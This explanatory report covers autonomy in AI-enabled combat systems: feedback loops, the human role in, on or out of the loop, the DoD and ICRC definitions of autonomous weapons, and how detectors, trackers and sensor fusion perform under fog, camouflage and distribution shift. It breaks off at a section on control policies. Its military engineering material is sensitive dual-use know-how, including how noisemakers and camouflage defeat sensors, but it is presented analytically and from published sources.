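# Self-control, self-regulation and self-actuation in AI-enabled combat systems

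## What self-control, self-regulation and self-actuation mean

A combat system is a weapon, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft that carries weapons, together with the sensors and computers that guide it. Some combat systems have long acted partly on their own. A naval mine, for example, can explode without anyone setting it off. In recent years armed forces have added artificial intelligence (AI) to many more systems, mostly as software that recognises objects in camera, radar or sonar data, plans a route, or chooses between actions. Engineers, commanders and lawyers all care about how much such a system does without a person and what a person can still stop, but they often use the same words to mean different things.

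In a November 2023 article in the *International Journal of Intelligent Systems*, Bin Rashid and co-authors wrote that AI increases the "self-control, self-regulation, and self-actuation" of combat systems. The phrase had already appeared in *Global Artificial Intelligence in Military Market 2018-2025*, a Research and Markets press release of 18 April 2018 that advertised a market forecast. Singh and Gulhane made the same claim in almost the same words in *8 key military applications for artificial intelligence in 2018*, an undated web article for the research firm MarketsandMarkets. The press release and the web article both forecast a market of $18.82 billion by 2025, so they probably draw on the same study. Neither defines the three terms or supports the claim with a measurement, and the press release lists the "unreliability of AI algorithms" among the market's main challenges.

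The phrase "self-control, self-regulation and self-actuation" is closer to marketing than to a research finding. To make it precise, this report adapts concepts from control engineering, the discipline behind thermostats and autopilots, although control engineers do not use the three terms as a set. A system has *self-control* when it chooses its own next action towards a goal that people have set; the term does not imply moral restraint. It has *self-regulation* when it measures its own state and corrects it to stay within set limits. It has *self-actuation* when it carries out a physical act, such as steering or firing, without a further human command.

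### The feedback loop

A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the set temperature, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. Engineers call this cycle a feedback loop. In a machine that moves or fires, the loop has four parts. A sensor, such as a camera or a hydrophone (an underwater microphone), produces a measurement. Software or circuitry turns the measurement into a state estimate, the system's best calculation of where it and other objects are and how they are moving. A control policy, a rule written by an engineer or learned from data, maps the estimate to an action. An actuator, such as a motor, a rudder or a firing circuit, turns the action into a physical effect. The sensor then measures the result, and the cycle repeats.

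Two short equations describe it:

u = π(x̂)

x′ = f(x, u)

Here x is the true state of the machine and its surroundings, such as its position, speed and heading and the location of a target. No part of the machine has access to x itself, so the policy, π, chooses the action u using x̂ ("x-hat"), the machine's estimate of x. The function f represents the physics, which takes the true state x and the action u and gives x′, the state one step later.

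A small calculation shows the effect of that gap. Let x be the error in a vehicle's heading, in degrees, and let the policy correct half of the estimated error in each cycle, so that u = −0.5x̂ and x′ = x + u. With a perfect estimate, an error of 8 degrees shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. Now suppose the compass reads 3 degrees too high, so that x̂ = x + 3. The same policy takes the true error from 8 to 2.5, then −0.25, then about −1.6, and it settles at −3, where the estimate is zero and the corrections stop. The vehicle then travels 3 degrees off course while its instruments show no error, because feedback corrects only the errors that the sensor can detect, not errors in the sensor itself.

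Even with a perfect sensor, the policy can also fail if its corrections are the wrong size. If it corrects by two and a half times the estimated error in each cycle, an error of 8 degrees becomes −12, then 18, then −27, and the vehicle swings wider each time.

In this cycle, self-control means that the machine, not a person, uses π to compute the next u. Self-regulation is a loop in which the relevant part of x is the machine's own condition, such as its depth, speed, temperature or remaining charge, and the goal is to keep every x′ within a set S of permitted values. Self-actuation is the last step, in which u reaches the actuator without a person's command in between. Steering and firing both count as self-actuation, but the machine can correct a wrong turn of the rudder after it shows up in the next measurement, while it cannot correct a detonation in any later cycle.

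This way of thinking developed alongside weapons research. Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, spent part of the Second World War working on how to predict an aircraft's path for anti-aircraft guns. In 1943 he, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow published *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, which tied purposeful behaviour to feedback and gave a target-seeking torpedo as an example of a machine with a built-in purpose. Wiener's book *Cybernetics* (1948) gave the field its name and treated animals and machines as the same kind of feedback loop.

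W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, gave a clear early account of self-regulation. His homeostat of the late 1940s consisted of four connected electrical units, each with a needle that had to stay near the centre of its range. When a needle left its limits, the unit switched at random to a new internal setting, and kept switching until the whole system was stable again. Ashby called the quantities that must stay within limits "essential variables". The homeostat had no model of what had disturbed it and needed only a measurement of its own condition and some other settings to try.

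### A torpedo of 1943

The American Mark 24, an acoustic homing torpedo, was a real example of the kind of weapon Wiener and his colleagues described. Allied aircraft dropped it on submerged German submarines from May 1943. It had no computer in the modern sense, yet it performed all three functions.

Hydrophones on different sides of the torpedo's body picked up propeller noise, and circuits compared how loud it was on each side. The difference served as a crude state estimate, such as louder to the left or louder below. The policy was to turn towards the louder side. The torpedo circled in search of a target until the noise was strong enough, then started chasing it without instructions from the aircrew. This was its self-control, and it served a goal that people had fixed when they built and dropped the torpedo.

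The last human command was the release from the aircraft. For self-regulation, a mechanism then held the torpedo at a set depth during the search. If the chase brought it too near the surface, the torpedo broke off and returned to circling, which protected Allied ships above. For self-actuation, motors moved the control surfaces, and contact with a hull set off the warhead.

Germany brought its own acoustic torpedo, the T5, into wide use against convoy escorts in the autumn of 1943, and the Allies soon responded with noisemakers that ships towed behind them. A noisemaker corrupts the state estimate x̂ but leaves the policy and actuators unaffected, so the torpedo steers accurately toward the wrong target, much as the vehicle with the faulty compass held a steady wrong course. The T5 could also home on the submarine that had fired it, because its hydrophones detected propeller noise and nothing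 in the loop identified whose vessel was making it. German crews therefore had orders to dive and keep quiet after launch.

In the torpedo, AI can replace the comparison of loudness with a detector, which is software that finds objects in sensor data and assigns each to a class with a confidence score. It can also replace the rule about turning to the louder side with a learned policy, and software can monitor more of the machine's own condition than a depth mechanism could. The actuator, however, hardly changes, because a firing circuit that closes on contact is already fully self-actuating, as is a mine. "AI increases self-actuation" is therefore the weakest part of the claim that Bin Rashid and co-authors repeated. AI may make designers and commanders more willing to remove the human command before firing, but that is more a decision about trust and permission than a new ability of the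 machine.

The word "AI" hides these differences. According to *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026), an article on the military debate, people use the word either loosely or as shorthand for one very specific type of system, and often don't make clear which they mean. A claim that AI improves a weapon is hard to assess unless its author says which part of the loop AI has taken over. Better detection and better steering require different evidence, and a weapon can improve at one without improving at the other.

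### Automatic and autonomous

Engineers usually call a machine automatic when it gives a fixed response to a given trigger, as a pressure mine does when it explodes under enough weight. Someone who knew the design could list in advance everything the machine will do. An autonomous machine has a goal and chooses among several actions based on its estimate of the situation, so a full list of its behaviour soon becomes too long to write. The difference is one of degree. The Mark 24 torpedo's rules would fit on a page, which makes it look automatic, but nobody could have predicted its exact path because it depended on what the submarine did.

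Ashby's law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), explains why designers move along this scale. It holds that a regulator needs at least as much variety in its responses as there is in the disturbances it has to counter. Open water with one submarine in it presents few kinds of disturbance, while a street presents more than hand-written rules can cover. Learned software appeals to designers largely because it offers a larger repertoire of responses. However, a larger repertoire does not guarantee the right response, and it leaves engineers with more behaviour to check.

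The scale applies to functions, so a single machine can sit at several points on it. *The Future of Destruction*, published by HDIAC, an information centre of the US Department of Defense, cites a definition from the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the department. The board defines autonomy as a "capability (or a set of capabilities)" that lets aspects of a system operate on their own "within programmed boundaries". Under this definition, some aspects of a system can be autonomous without the whole system being so. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, warn against the common mistake of treating autonomy in particular functions as autonomy of the whole system.

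A useful description of a system's autonomy has to name the function it applies to, such as steering, selecting targets or firing. Consider a drone that holds its height and finds its own route but waits for a person to choose what it will attack, and a tank that a crew drives in the ordinary way while a protection system on its hull detects and shoots at incoming projectiles by itself. For the use of force, the tank should be called autonomous and the drone manned, although most people would label them the other way round.

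### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the human role refer to the same loop. A person is *in the loop* when the machine cannot act until that person gives a command. A person is *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself while the person supervises and can stop or override it. A person is *out of the loop* when the machine acts by itself and nobody can intervene in time, or at all.

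The three arrangements for firing can be written as simple logic. Let a = 1 when the policy's output is to fire the weapon, h = 1 when a person has consented, and v = 1 when a person has vetoed firing. Each is 0 otherwise.

| Position of the human | The weapon fires when | If the human sends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | a × h = 1 | It holds fire |
| On the loop | a × (1 − v) = 1 | It fires |
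| Out of the loop | a = 1 | It fires |

The practical difference is in the third column. If a radio link fails or the operator is looking at another screen, h stays at 0 in the first arrangement and the weapon waits, while in the second v stays at 0 and the weapon goes ahead. On-the-loop control therefore gives the same result as no control whenever the supervisor is absent, slow or cut off, unless the designers add a rule that makes the weapon hold fire when it loses contact.

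Whether a human is in or out of the loop also depends on the function. The crew that dropped a Mark 24 was in the loop for the release and out of it for everything afterwards. So saying that a weapon "has a human in the loop" means little without specifying which decision the human makes and how long before the strike.

The distinction now matters in US policy. In April 2026 the US military approved a revision of its targeting doctrine without publishing it. Bloomberg News reviewed the revision, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes present practice as "human in the loop" systems, "in which a human initiates actions", and envisages future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms of the table, that is a move from consent to veto. The doctrine also allows that the speed of future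 warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the doctrine because the official was describing current technology, but the assurance depends heavily on which decisions count as critical.

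### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon system

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for members of the US Congress, notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees the same gap behind the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons. The definitions used by the United States, the largest military spender, and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which acts as guardian of the law of war, nevertheless carry particular weight.

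*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense policy better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using the weapon against it. The definition includes weapons with a person on the loop, meaning a supervisor who can override them. A *semi-autonomous* weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find and track potential targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself in the last part of its flight.

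A newer text may already have replaced the directive's definitions of January 2023. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by early September 2026, and a review every year after that.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses nearly the same words. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapon systems as those that select and engage one or more targets without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, sensor readings of heat, movement, weight, sound or some other signal trigger the force when they match a "generalized 'target profile'", such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. An earlier statement of the ICRC's position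 describes a weapon that "self-initiates or triggers a strike", which is about as close as official language comes to self-actuation. The ICRC is most concerned that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

Neither definition requires AI, and the ICRC states that the technology may be rudimentary. A weapon that is autonomous only in navigation meets neither definition. The two definitions agree on the central cases but differ on borderline ones, which include the older weapons.

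| System | Department of Defense (January 2023) | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's defensive gun that selects and fires at incoming missiles under supervision | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous |
| Armed drone that navigates by itself to a target an operator has selected | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous on that ground |
| Mine | Outside the directive | Autonomous, though "unsophisticated" |
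| Homing torpedo dropped on a submarine the crew has sighted | Semi-autonomous | Unclear |

The ICRC and the Department of Defense disagree most plainly about mines. A mine stays in place until a signal from its surroundings sets it off, and whoever laid it cannot tell what it will strike or when. The ICRC sees this as the simplest form of autonomous weapon. The Department of Defense excludes mines from its directive, so the question of whether they fit its definition does not arise.

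The torpedo is harder to classify. The Department of Defense counts a homing munition that finds its target after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that only selected targets are within the seeker's reach when it switches on. An aircrew that sees a submarine dive and drops a Mark 24 beside it fits that description well. The ICRC's text can be read either way. It excludes weapons whose autonomy consists in "locking on" to pre-defined targets, and the crew did have one submarine in mind. But the torpedo could not recognise that submarine. It responded to propeller noise in general, which is a target profile, and the ICRC lists sound as a trigger.

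If the same crew drops the same torpedo into a strait because enemy submarines sometimes pass through it, the torpedo now counts as autonomous under both definitions, since a general class of targets is not a "specific target group" under the directive. Only the crew's knowledge has changed, so an inspector who took the torpedo apart could not tell which category it belonged to. The directive's phrase about probability also sets no figure, so two honest officers could classify the same drop differently.

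Another dispute is over what counts as part of the weapon. The ICRC excludes decision support systems, meaning software that helps people decide, from its analysis. CSIS would treat the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. For example, software might compile and rank a list of coordinates, an officer might approve some of them, and a missile might fly there a minute later. The missile itself selects nothing, but software does most of the selecting in the chain as a whole. The case for calling the chain semi-autonomous then depends on how much the officer decided when approving the coordinates.

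## How AI processes sensor data for a combat system

When an officer approves coordinates ranked by software, the quality of the underlying data limits the quality of the decision. That data starts as raw sensor readings, which a series of processing steps turns into the state estimate x̂ that the rest of the feedback loop depends on. Promoters of military AI claim that it lets military systems handle more data more effectively. In *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Grand-Clément (2023) lists the "analysis of large amounts of varied data" among AI's strengths but warns that a lack of good data limits its accuracy.

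Claims about speed and accuracy need different evidence. A computer can process more images in an hour than a team of analysts can. Its results may also be more accurate, but that depends on the processing step, because engineers solved several of the steps decades ago without AI.

### From measurements to tracks

A radar measures the time an echo takes to return, rather than directly reporting "a truck at 108 m". An echo that returns after one microsecond comes from an object about 150 m away. A camera records a grid of brightness values. Every reading contains some random error, and engineers describe the spread of the errors by their variance, which is the average squared error. The square root of the variance gives a typical error, so a variance of 16 square metres corresponds to about 4 m.

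Filtering reduces the error by combining each new measurement with a prediction from earlier ones. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which the Hungarian-born American engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960 and which NASA soon used for navigation in the Apollo programme. Suppose the filter predicts that a vehicle is 100 m away, with a variance of 16, and the radar then measures 110 m, with a variance of 4. The filter first computes the gain, K, which is the share of the disagreement that it will correct:

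K = 16 / (16 + 4) = 0.8

It then moves the prediction by that share of the 10 m difference and lowers the variance:

x̂ = 100 + 0.8 × (110 − 100) = 108 m

new variance = (1 − 0.8) × 16 = 3.2

The estimate is closer to the measurement than to the prediction because the measurement was more reliable. The estimate's variance is lower than that of either input. For the next cycle, the filter moves the estimate forward using the vehicle's estimated speed and adds some variance because the driver may brake or turn. If it adds 12.8, the variance returns to 16 and the next gain is again 0.8. If the radar then misses the vehicle, the filter cannot correct the prediction, and the variance grows to 28.8 after one missed measurement and 41.6 after two.

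A learned model can improve little on the filter when an object moves roughly as the filter assumes and the sensor's errors are random with a known variance. The filter does badly when those assumptions are false. If the radar always reads 10 m too far, the estimate settles about 10 m off while the computed variance stays small, as with the faulty compass in the earlier example.

When several vehicles are in view, the software also has to decide which track, or running estimate for one object, each measurement belongs to. It first rules out implausible pairs. In the example above, the prediction and the measurement have a combined variance of 20, so they typically differ by about 4.5 m. Software commonly accepts differences up to three times that size, about 13 m. A reading of 110 m could therefore belong to the vehicle, but the software would rule out a reading of 130 m.

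Several pairings may still be plausible. Suppose the filter predicts vehicle A at 100 m and vehicle B at 112 m, and the radar returns readings of 107 m and 118 m. The closest pair is B with 107 m, 5 m apart, but that leaves A with a reading 18 m away. Pairing A with 107 m and B with 118 m gives differences of 7 m and 6 m, a much better overall fit. Classical algorithms find the best overall pairing quickly, even for hundreds of objects. More elaborate versions keep several pairings until later measurements show which is correct.

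Matching can swap two vehicles' tracks when the vehicles pass closer to each other than the size of the position errors. A track that began on a military truck may then continue on a civilian lorry, still labelled "military truck". Learned models can help by comparing how the objects look as well as where they are.

Video trackers get their measurements from a learned detector, so a track is only as good as the detections. In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026) added artificial fog to videos of small drones in the sky and ran two widely used trackers, both of which predict motion with a Kalman filter. To score the tracking, they added up the misses, false alarms and swapped identities, divided the total by the number of real objects counted across all frames, and subtracted the result from 1. On one sample video,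 with a small detector trained only on clear images, the score fell from 1.000 in clear air to 0.265 in moderate fog and 0.000 in heavy fog, because the tracker could not make up for the missed detections.

### Fusing several sensors

The Kalman calculation can also combine sensors. If a second sensor measures the same vehicle with a variance of 3.2, the filter can merge its reading with the first estimate and halve the variance to 1.6. This works only if the sensors' errors are independent. Two cameras looking through the same fog will often make the same mistake, and a filter that treats their errors as independent counts the same weak evidence twice.

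Classical fusion suits sensors that report comparable quantities, such as range or bearing, but is much less suited to combining pictures. A colour camera and an infrared camera, which records heat, produce different patterns for the same truck, and nobody can write a formula that identifies a truck from the combined patterns. Learned models significantly improved this kind of fusion. In early fusion, a single network receives both pictures and learns from them together. In late fusion, each picture has its own detector, and software merges the boxes that the detectors draw around objects. *Early versus Late RGB–Infrared Fusion for Counter-UAV Detection* (2026) found that early fusion detected drones more accurately, while late fusion remained usable when the cameras were misaligned.

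*Tri-Modal Fusion Transformers for UAV-based Object Detection* (Iaboni and Abichandani, 2026) measures what each sensor contributes to object detection. The researchers flew a drone over a university campus by day and night with a colour camera, a thermal camera and an event camera, which records only changes in brightness. People drew or checked boxes around 24,223 vehicles in 10,489 images. The researchers scored the results by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, places them accurately and raises fewer false alarms.

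The model reached 84.24 mAP with colour, thermal and event cameras together, 83.42 with colour and thermal, and only 66.32 with colour and event, so most of the benefit came from the thermal camera. The 0.8-point gain from adding the event camera is hard to rely on, because the full model's score is 84.24 in one of the article's comparisons and 82.24 in another. There is also no score for the colour camera alone, so the experiment can't be used to measure how much fusion adds to an ordinary camera.

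### Navigating by terrain

A combat system also has to estimate its own position. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and a computer adds up the readings to estimate how far the vehicle has moved. Small errors accumulate quickly. A constant acceleration error of 0.001 m/s², about a ten-thousandth of gravity, makes the position estimate wrong by 180 m after ten minutes (½ × 0.001 × 600²). Satellite positioning normally corrects this drift, but its signals are weak and armies routinely jam them.

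Cruise missiles of the 1980s found their position without modern AI by measuring the height of the ground beneath them and comparing the profile with a stored map. Some also compared a camera picture with a stored picture of the area. A match gives a position, which the Kalman filter can use like any other measurement. The height method needs hills, because one stretch of flat land or open sea has much the same profile as any other. The picture method could fail when snow, shadows or a new building changed the scene.

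Learned models changed how navigation systems compare images. Engineers train a network on many pairs of images of the same place, taken in different seasons, at different hours or from different heights, so that it produces similar numerical descriptions for both. The system can then match a drone's camera view with a satellite image taken months earlier. It still finds few distinctive features over water, unbroken snow or identical fields, and shelling can alter a town beyond recognition. A wrong match that the system rates as reliable does more harm than no match, because the navigation filter then shifts a fairly good position estimate towards a bad one.

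### How a detector learns

The largest change came in recognising objects in images. Older software looked for features that engineers had chosen, such as edges, hot spots or an outline that matched a template. This worked for a ship on a calm sea or a hot engine against a cold sky, but a tank half hidden by a hedge can look too many different ways for anyone to list.

To train a modern detector, people draw a box around each object in thousands of images and label it with a class, such as "truck". A neural network, a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers, takes in an image and produces boxes, classes and confidence scores. A formula measures how far these are from the human labels, and the training program changes each number slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the images, the engineers test the network on images not used in training.

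The network can lower its error by using any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns in the background, and nothing in this procedure makes it use the features a person would. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) tested this with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture of the ground from echoes collected along a flight path and works at night and through cloud. With the vehicle removed from the picture, a trained network still identified the correct vehicle type 63.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing among the 40 types in the data set. The network had learned which vehicle had stood on which piece of ground, which does not help it identify vehicles on a battlefield.

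### Thresholds and false alarms

A detector gives each detection a confidence score from 0 to 1. Users set a threshold, and the software discards any detection that scores below it. The score does not always match the probability that the detection is correct. For example, fewer than 90% of detections with a score of 0.9 may be correct, especially in unfamiliar conditions.

Lowering a detector's threshold increases its sensitivity, also called recall, which is the share of real targets it finds. It also reduces specificity, the share of other objects the detector correctly ignores, so there are more false alarms. Raising the threshold does the reverse. The right threshold depends on the use. A ship's crew may accept many false alarms to avoid missing one missile, but if a weapon attacks vehicles on a public road, one false alarm can kill a bus full of people.

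The problem is much worse than it looks from the percentages when targets are rare. Suppose a camera passes over 1,000 objects, 10 of which are real targets, and the detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%.

true detections = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

false detections = 0.02 × 990 = 19.8

share of alarms that are right = 9.5 / (9.5 + 19.8) ≈ 32%

If a detector scans 10 targets and 990 other objects, detects 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 2% of the other objects, about two in three of its alarms are false. This happens even though it classifies nearly 98% of all the objects correctly, because non-targets greatly outnumber targets. The share of false alarms changes sharply with the number of targets, the number of objects and the threshold.

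| Situation | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 targets among 1,000 objects | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 100 targets among 1,000 objects | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| 10 targets among 10,000 objects | 9.5 | 199.8 | 5% |
| 10 targets among 1,000 objects, higher threshold (sensitivity 80%, specificity 99.8%) | 8 | 2 | 80% |

In the third row, the same detector searches ten times as many objects, but the extra area contains no targets, so it finds nothing new and raises ten times as many false alarms. A person or another program must then separate the 9.5 real targets from about 200 false alarms, and people who review AI-generated target lists do not always catch the errors. Handling more data from a wider search therefore helps only if specificity also rises.

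A second look can greatly reduce false alarms if its errors are independent of the first look's. Only 0.4 of the 19.8 false alarms would then remain, along with 9 of the true ones, so about 96% of the remaining alarms would be right. But a rock that resembles a tank in one frame will usually resemble one in the next. A thermal camera offers a more independent check, since a cold rock that looks like a tank in colour may look like a rock in infrared.

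### Why the computing moves on board

A drone can run its object detector on board and send only the results, which takes much less bandwidth than sending video to a powerful computer on the ground. Uncompressed high-definition video takes about 1.5 gigabits per second (1920 × 1080 pixels, 24 bits each, 30 times a second), far more than most military radio links can carry. Compression reduces that to a few megabits per second, but it tends to discard fine detail, and a distant vehicle may appear in the image as little more than fine detail. A list of 20 detected objects at 40 bytes each, updated 30 times a second, needs only about 0.2 megabits per second.

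Sending sensor data to a ground station for processing also causes delay. A vehicle travelling at 30 m/s moves 15 m during a half-second round trip, so the result describes a place it has already left. If jamming or a hill blocks the link, a machine without onboard processing cannot recognise anything. That is a strong reason to put an AI computer in an attack drone, and Ukrainian officials have reported finding such computers in Russian ones.

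Faster image processing on a small aircraft comes with lower accuracy, because the aircraft can supply only limited electrical power and has to shed the heat. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) compared detectors for civil drone imagery on small onboard computers. On a computer that drew about 11 watts, the paper's own detector processed 24.3 images a second. Two other detectors processed 37.3 and 41.5 images a second but scored 2.9 and 4.4 mAP points lower. A larger onboard computer ran the more accurate detector at 65.4 images a second, so the loss of accuracy depends on how large a computer the aircraft can carry.

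Engineers also save memory and power by storing the network's numbers less precisely. Each number usually takes 32 bits. An 8-bit number takes a quarter of the space but can have only 256 values. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) describes a civilian project that detects children on camera. A 16-bit copy of its detector lost 0.2 to 0.4 per cent in accuracy, and an 8-bit copy lost 3 to 5 per cent. The team chose the 16-bit copy for its field trial.

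The conversion can also go badly wrong. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) reports an 8-bit copy that took up about a quarter of the original's memory but detected nothing. It still drew boxes, but every class score was zero. The researchers did not find the cause, so the result is weak evidence about 8-bit networks in general. It does show that testing the original network is no substitute for testing the converted copy that will fly.

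### Developers' claims and military tests

Companies make much broader claims about their products than any of these tests would support. *Stop Saying “AI”* gives the example of MetaConstellation, a platform from the American data company Palantir that combines information from satellites, radars, acoustic sensors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. According to Palantir, the platform can alert users when conditions they have set are met, and it answers questions in plain English. These descriptions include no error rates, and the article notes that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without further scrutiny. Clearview AI says that it has collected 2 billion face images from Russian social media for its recognition system, which it has offered to Ukraine, but the system's reliability remains unclear.

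Research articles are not always a better guide. *AI-Driven Tactical Communications and Networking for Defense* (Monzon Baeza, Parada and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier work on military AI and found that many studies were theoretical or limited to controlled environments, with no evidence from real operations.

The best public test on military footage comes from a European consortium that includes research institutes and arms companies. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) ran eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 video frames from France and Norway. The frames show people, cars and armoured vehicles, some behind trees or in snow and rain. The footage has never been public, so no detector could have been trained on it.

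Average precision (AP) combines recall with precision, the share of detections that are right, so a score of 30 does not mean that the detector finds 30% of the objects. AP averages precision over all levels of recall, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient, and mAP is the mean AP over all classes. A detection usually counts as right if its box and the human-drawn box overlap by at least half of the total area they cover. A stricter version of the measure averages the results for required overlaps from 50% to 95%.

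Even by the more lenient measure, the best detector scored 29.3 out of 100 on all the footage, and the best score on footage from the air was 27.1. For small objects seen from the air, no detector exceeded 10 by the stricter measure, whereas every unmodified detector scored at least 58 on large images of people. *Towards UAV Detection in the Real World* (2026) explains that detectors that work from ordinary colour images depend on shape, and an object only a few pixels across has hardly any. Iaboni and Abichandani saw the same pattern when they checked a pretrained detector's first suggestions against the final labels for 723 frames. The detector had missed 263 of 2,411 vehicles, and 168 of the missed vehicles were small or distant.

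These scores probably understate what a purpose-built military detector could achieve. The detectors in the European test had learned only from civilian images, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still essential. Some of the lost points also matter little in practice. A detector that found a tank but left the gun barrel outside its box scored lower because the box overlapped less with the human label. But the test was easier than a real targeting task in one important respect. It merged tanks, lorries and family cars into a single "vehicle" class, so a detector could score well without being able to tell a military vehicle from a civilian one.

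Additional training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities raised one detector's score on images taken from the air from 17.5 to 27.1, but lowered its score on images taken from the ground from 26.9 to 18.9. Larger networks generally did better in this test, which is a drawback for systems with small onboard computers. But Iaboni and Abichandani found that a network with 60 million adjustable numbers beat one with 197 million on their modest data set. They attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the larger network learned peculiarities of the training images that did not carry over to new ones. More computing power is therefore of limited use without more training data.

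### When conditions change

The civilian-trained detectors processed images with tanks, snow and camera angles that were rare or absent in their training images. Engineers call this difference between training and use "distribution shift". Three experiments from 2026 each isolated one kind of shift.

Iaboni and Abichandani trained their three-camera detector on daytime images and tested it at night. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) took colour video of drones, filmed from the ground, and added ten levels of artificial fog to the same images. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 pictures of uncamouflaged military vehicles and tested it on 303 real pictures of vehicles under foliage, netting or special camouflage covers. Each team also trained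 a detector on a mixture of familiar and changed images to see how much of the lost performance this could recover.

| Change | Source | Score in familiar conditions | Score after the change | Score after the change, with mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | Iaboni and Abichandani | 84.5 | 70.5 | 80.0 |
| Heavy artificial fog | *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* | 56.7 | 2.2 | 9.3 |
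| Camouflage | Stein and colleagues | 86.6 | 56.8 | 69.9 |

All the scores are mAP, but they come from different data sets, so they can be compared only within a row. In the night row, the familiar score is for a detector trained on night images.

Mixed training helped in every case but never fully restored the score for familiar conditions. It recovered up to 32 points in moderate fog but only about 7 in the heaviest fog, presumably because the image no longer held enough information. It also lowered the score in clear air by 5 points. The simulated fog was crude, always thickest in the middle of the picture whatever the real distances, so the figures show how sharply a detector's score can fall, not how it would perform on a particular foggy day. The same article cites an earlier experiment in which the best detector lost up to 50.6 points in simulated torrential rain.

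The type of error a detector makes matters as much as its score. Pouladi and colleagues found that fog mostly caused missed drones and added comparatively few false alarms. An air-defence weapon that fails to detect a drone lets an attack through. In a weapon that attacks ground targets, failing to detect a target may be safer than a false alarm because the weapon does not fire, but if the same software is supposed to detect civilians near the target, missing them removes the reason to hold fire.

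The camouflage test used close-up pictures taken from ground level, and the vehicles generally stayed visible under their covers. The main difficulty was telling similar types apart, so the drop of almost 30 points mostly reflects classification errors and does not show how well camouflage hides a vehicle from a drone. Stein and colleagues recovered 13 of those points without any real camouflaged pictures, by using an image generator to add camouflage to the training photographs. Covering parts of the vehicles with black bars recovered almost 6. Neither method noticeably lowered the score on uncamouflaged vehicles. The generator produced convincing branches and nets, which are common in ordinary photographs, but did poorly on specialised military covers until the team adapted it with 14 real examples.

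A force that anticipates a change in conditions can prepare for part of it. But *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) describes object detection from drones in bad conditions as underexplored, and an opponent trying to deceive the sensors will look for a change that nobody anticipated.

Radar avoids the problems of fog and darkness, but radar recognition also loses accuracy when conditions differ from those in the training data. Researchers tested vehicle recognition for years on a radar data set called MSTAR. *SAR-GTR* (2025) notes that many algorithms have already reached their peak on it, partly because its images come from idealised conditions. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a larger and more varied data set of 40 civilian vehicle types. Methods that had scored close to 99% on earlier data scored lower on this set, even under its standard conditions. Accuracy fell much further when networks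 trained on simple backgrounds were tested on cluttered ones, or when the radar viewed the vehicles from a very different angle than in training. *ATRNet-STAR* reports no good remedy for either problem.

The background shortcut explains part of the loss. When *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* removed the background from the images, accuracy in unfamiliar scenes rose by 8 points. The experiments also compared 14 sets of training angles, using the same amount of training data for each. Accuracy depended on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle, not on the number of training angles in itself.

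That finding is a problem for anyone who has to recognise new enemy equipment. An ordinary detector has a fixed list of classes, so it will either ignore a new vehicle or assign it to the most similar class. Adding a class may not take many pictures. Stein and colleagues used 24 training photographs per vehicle type, and they cite earlier work that improved detection by adapting an image generator with as few as eight. But the first pictures of a new vehicle often show it from ground level in good light, at a parade or by a roadside, while a drone will see it from above, at a distance and possibly under camouflage netting.

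## How a combat system chooses its own actions

A combat system's control policy, π, chooses its actions based on the state estimate, which might place an enemy aircraft 2 km ahead in a left turn. Engineers can write the policy as rules, have software search for a good plan, or use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, usually in simulation. All three methods give a machine self-control, but they differ in how much of its behaviour people decide in advance.

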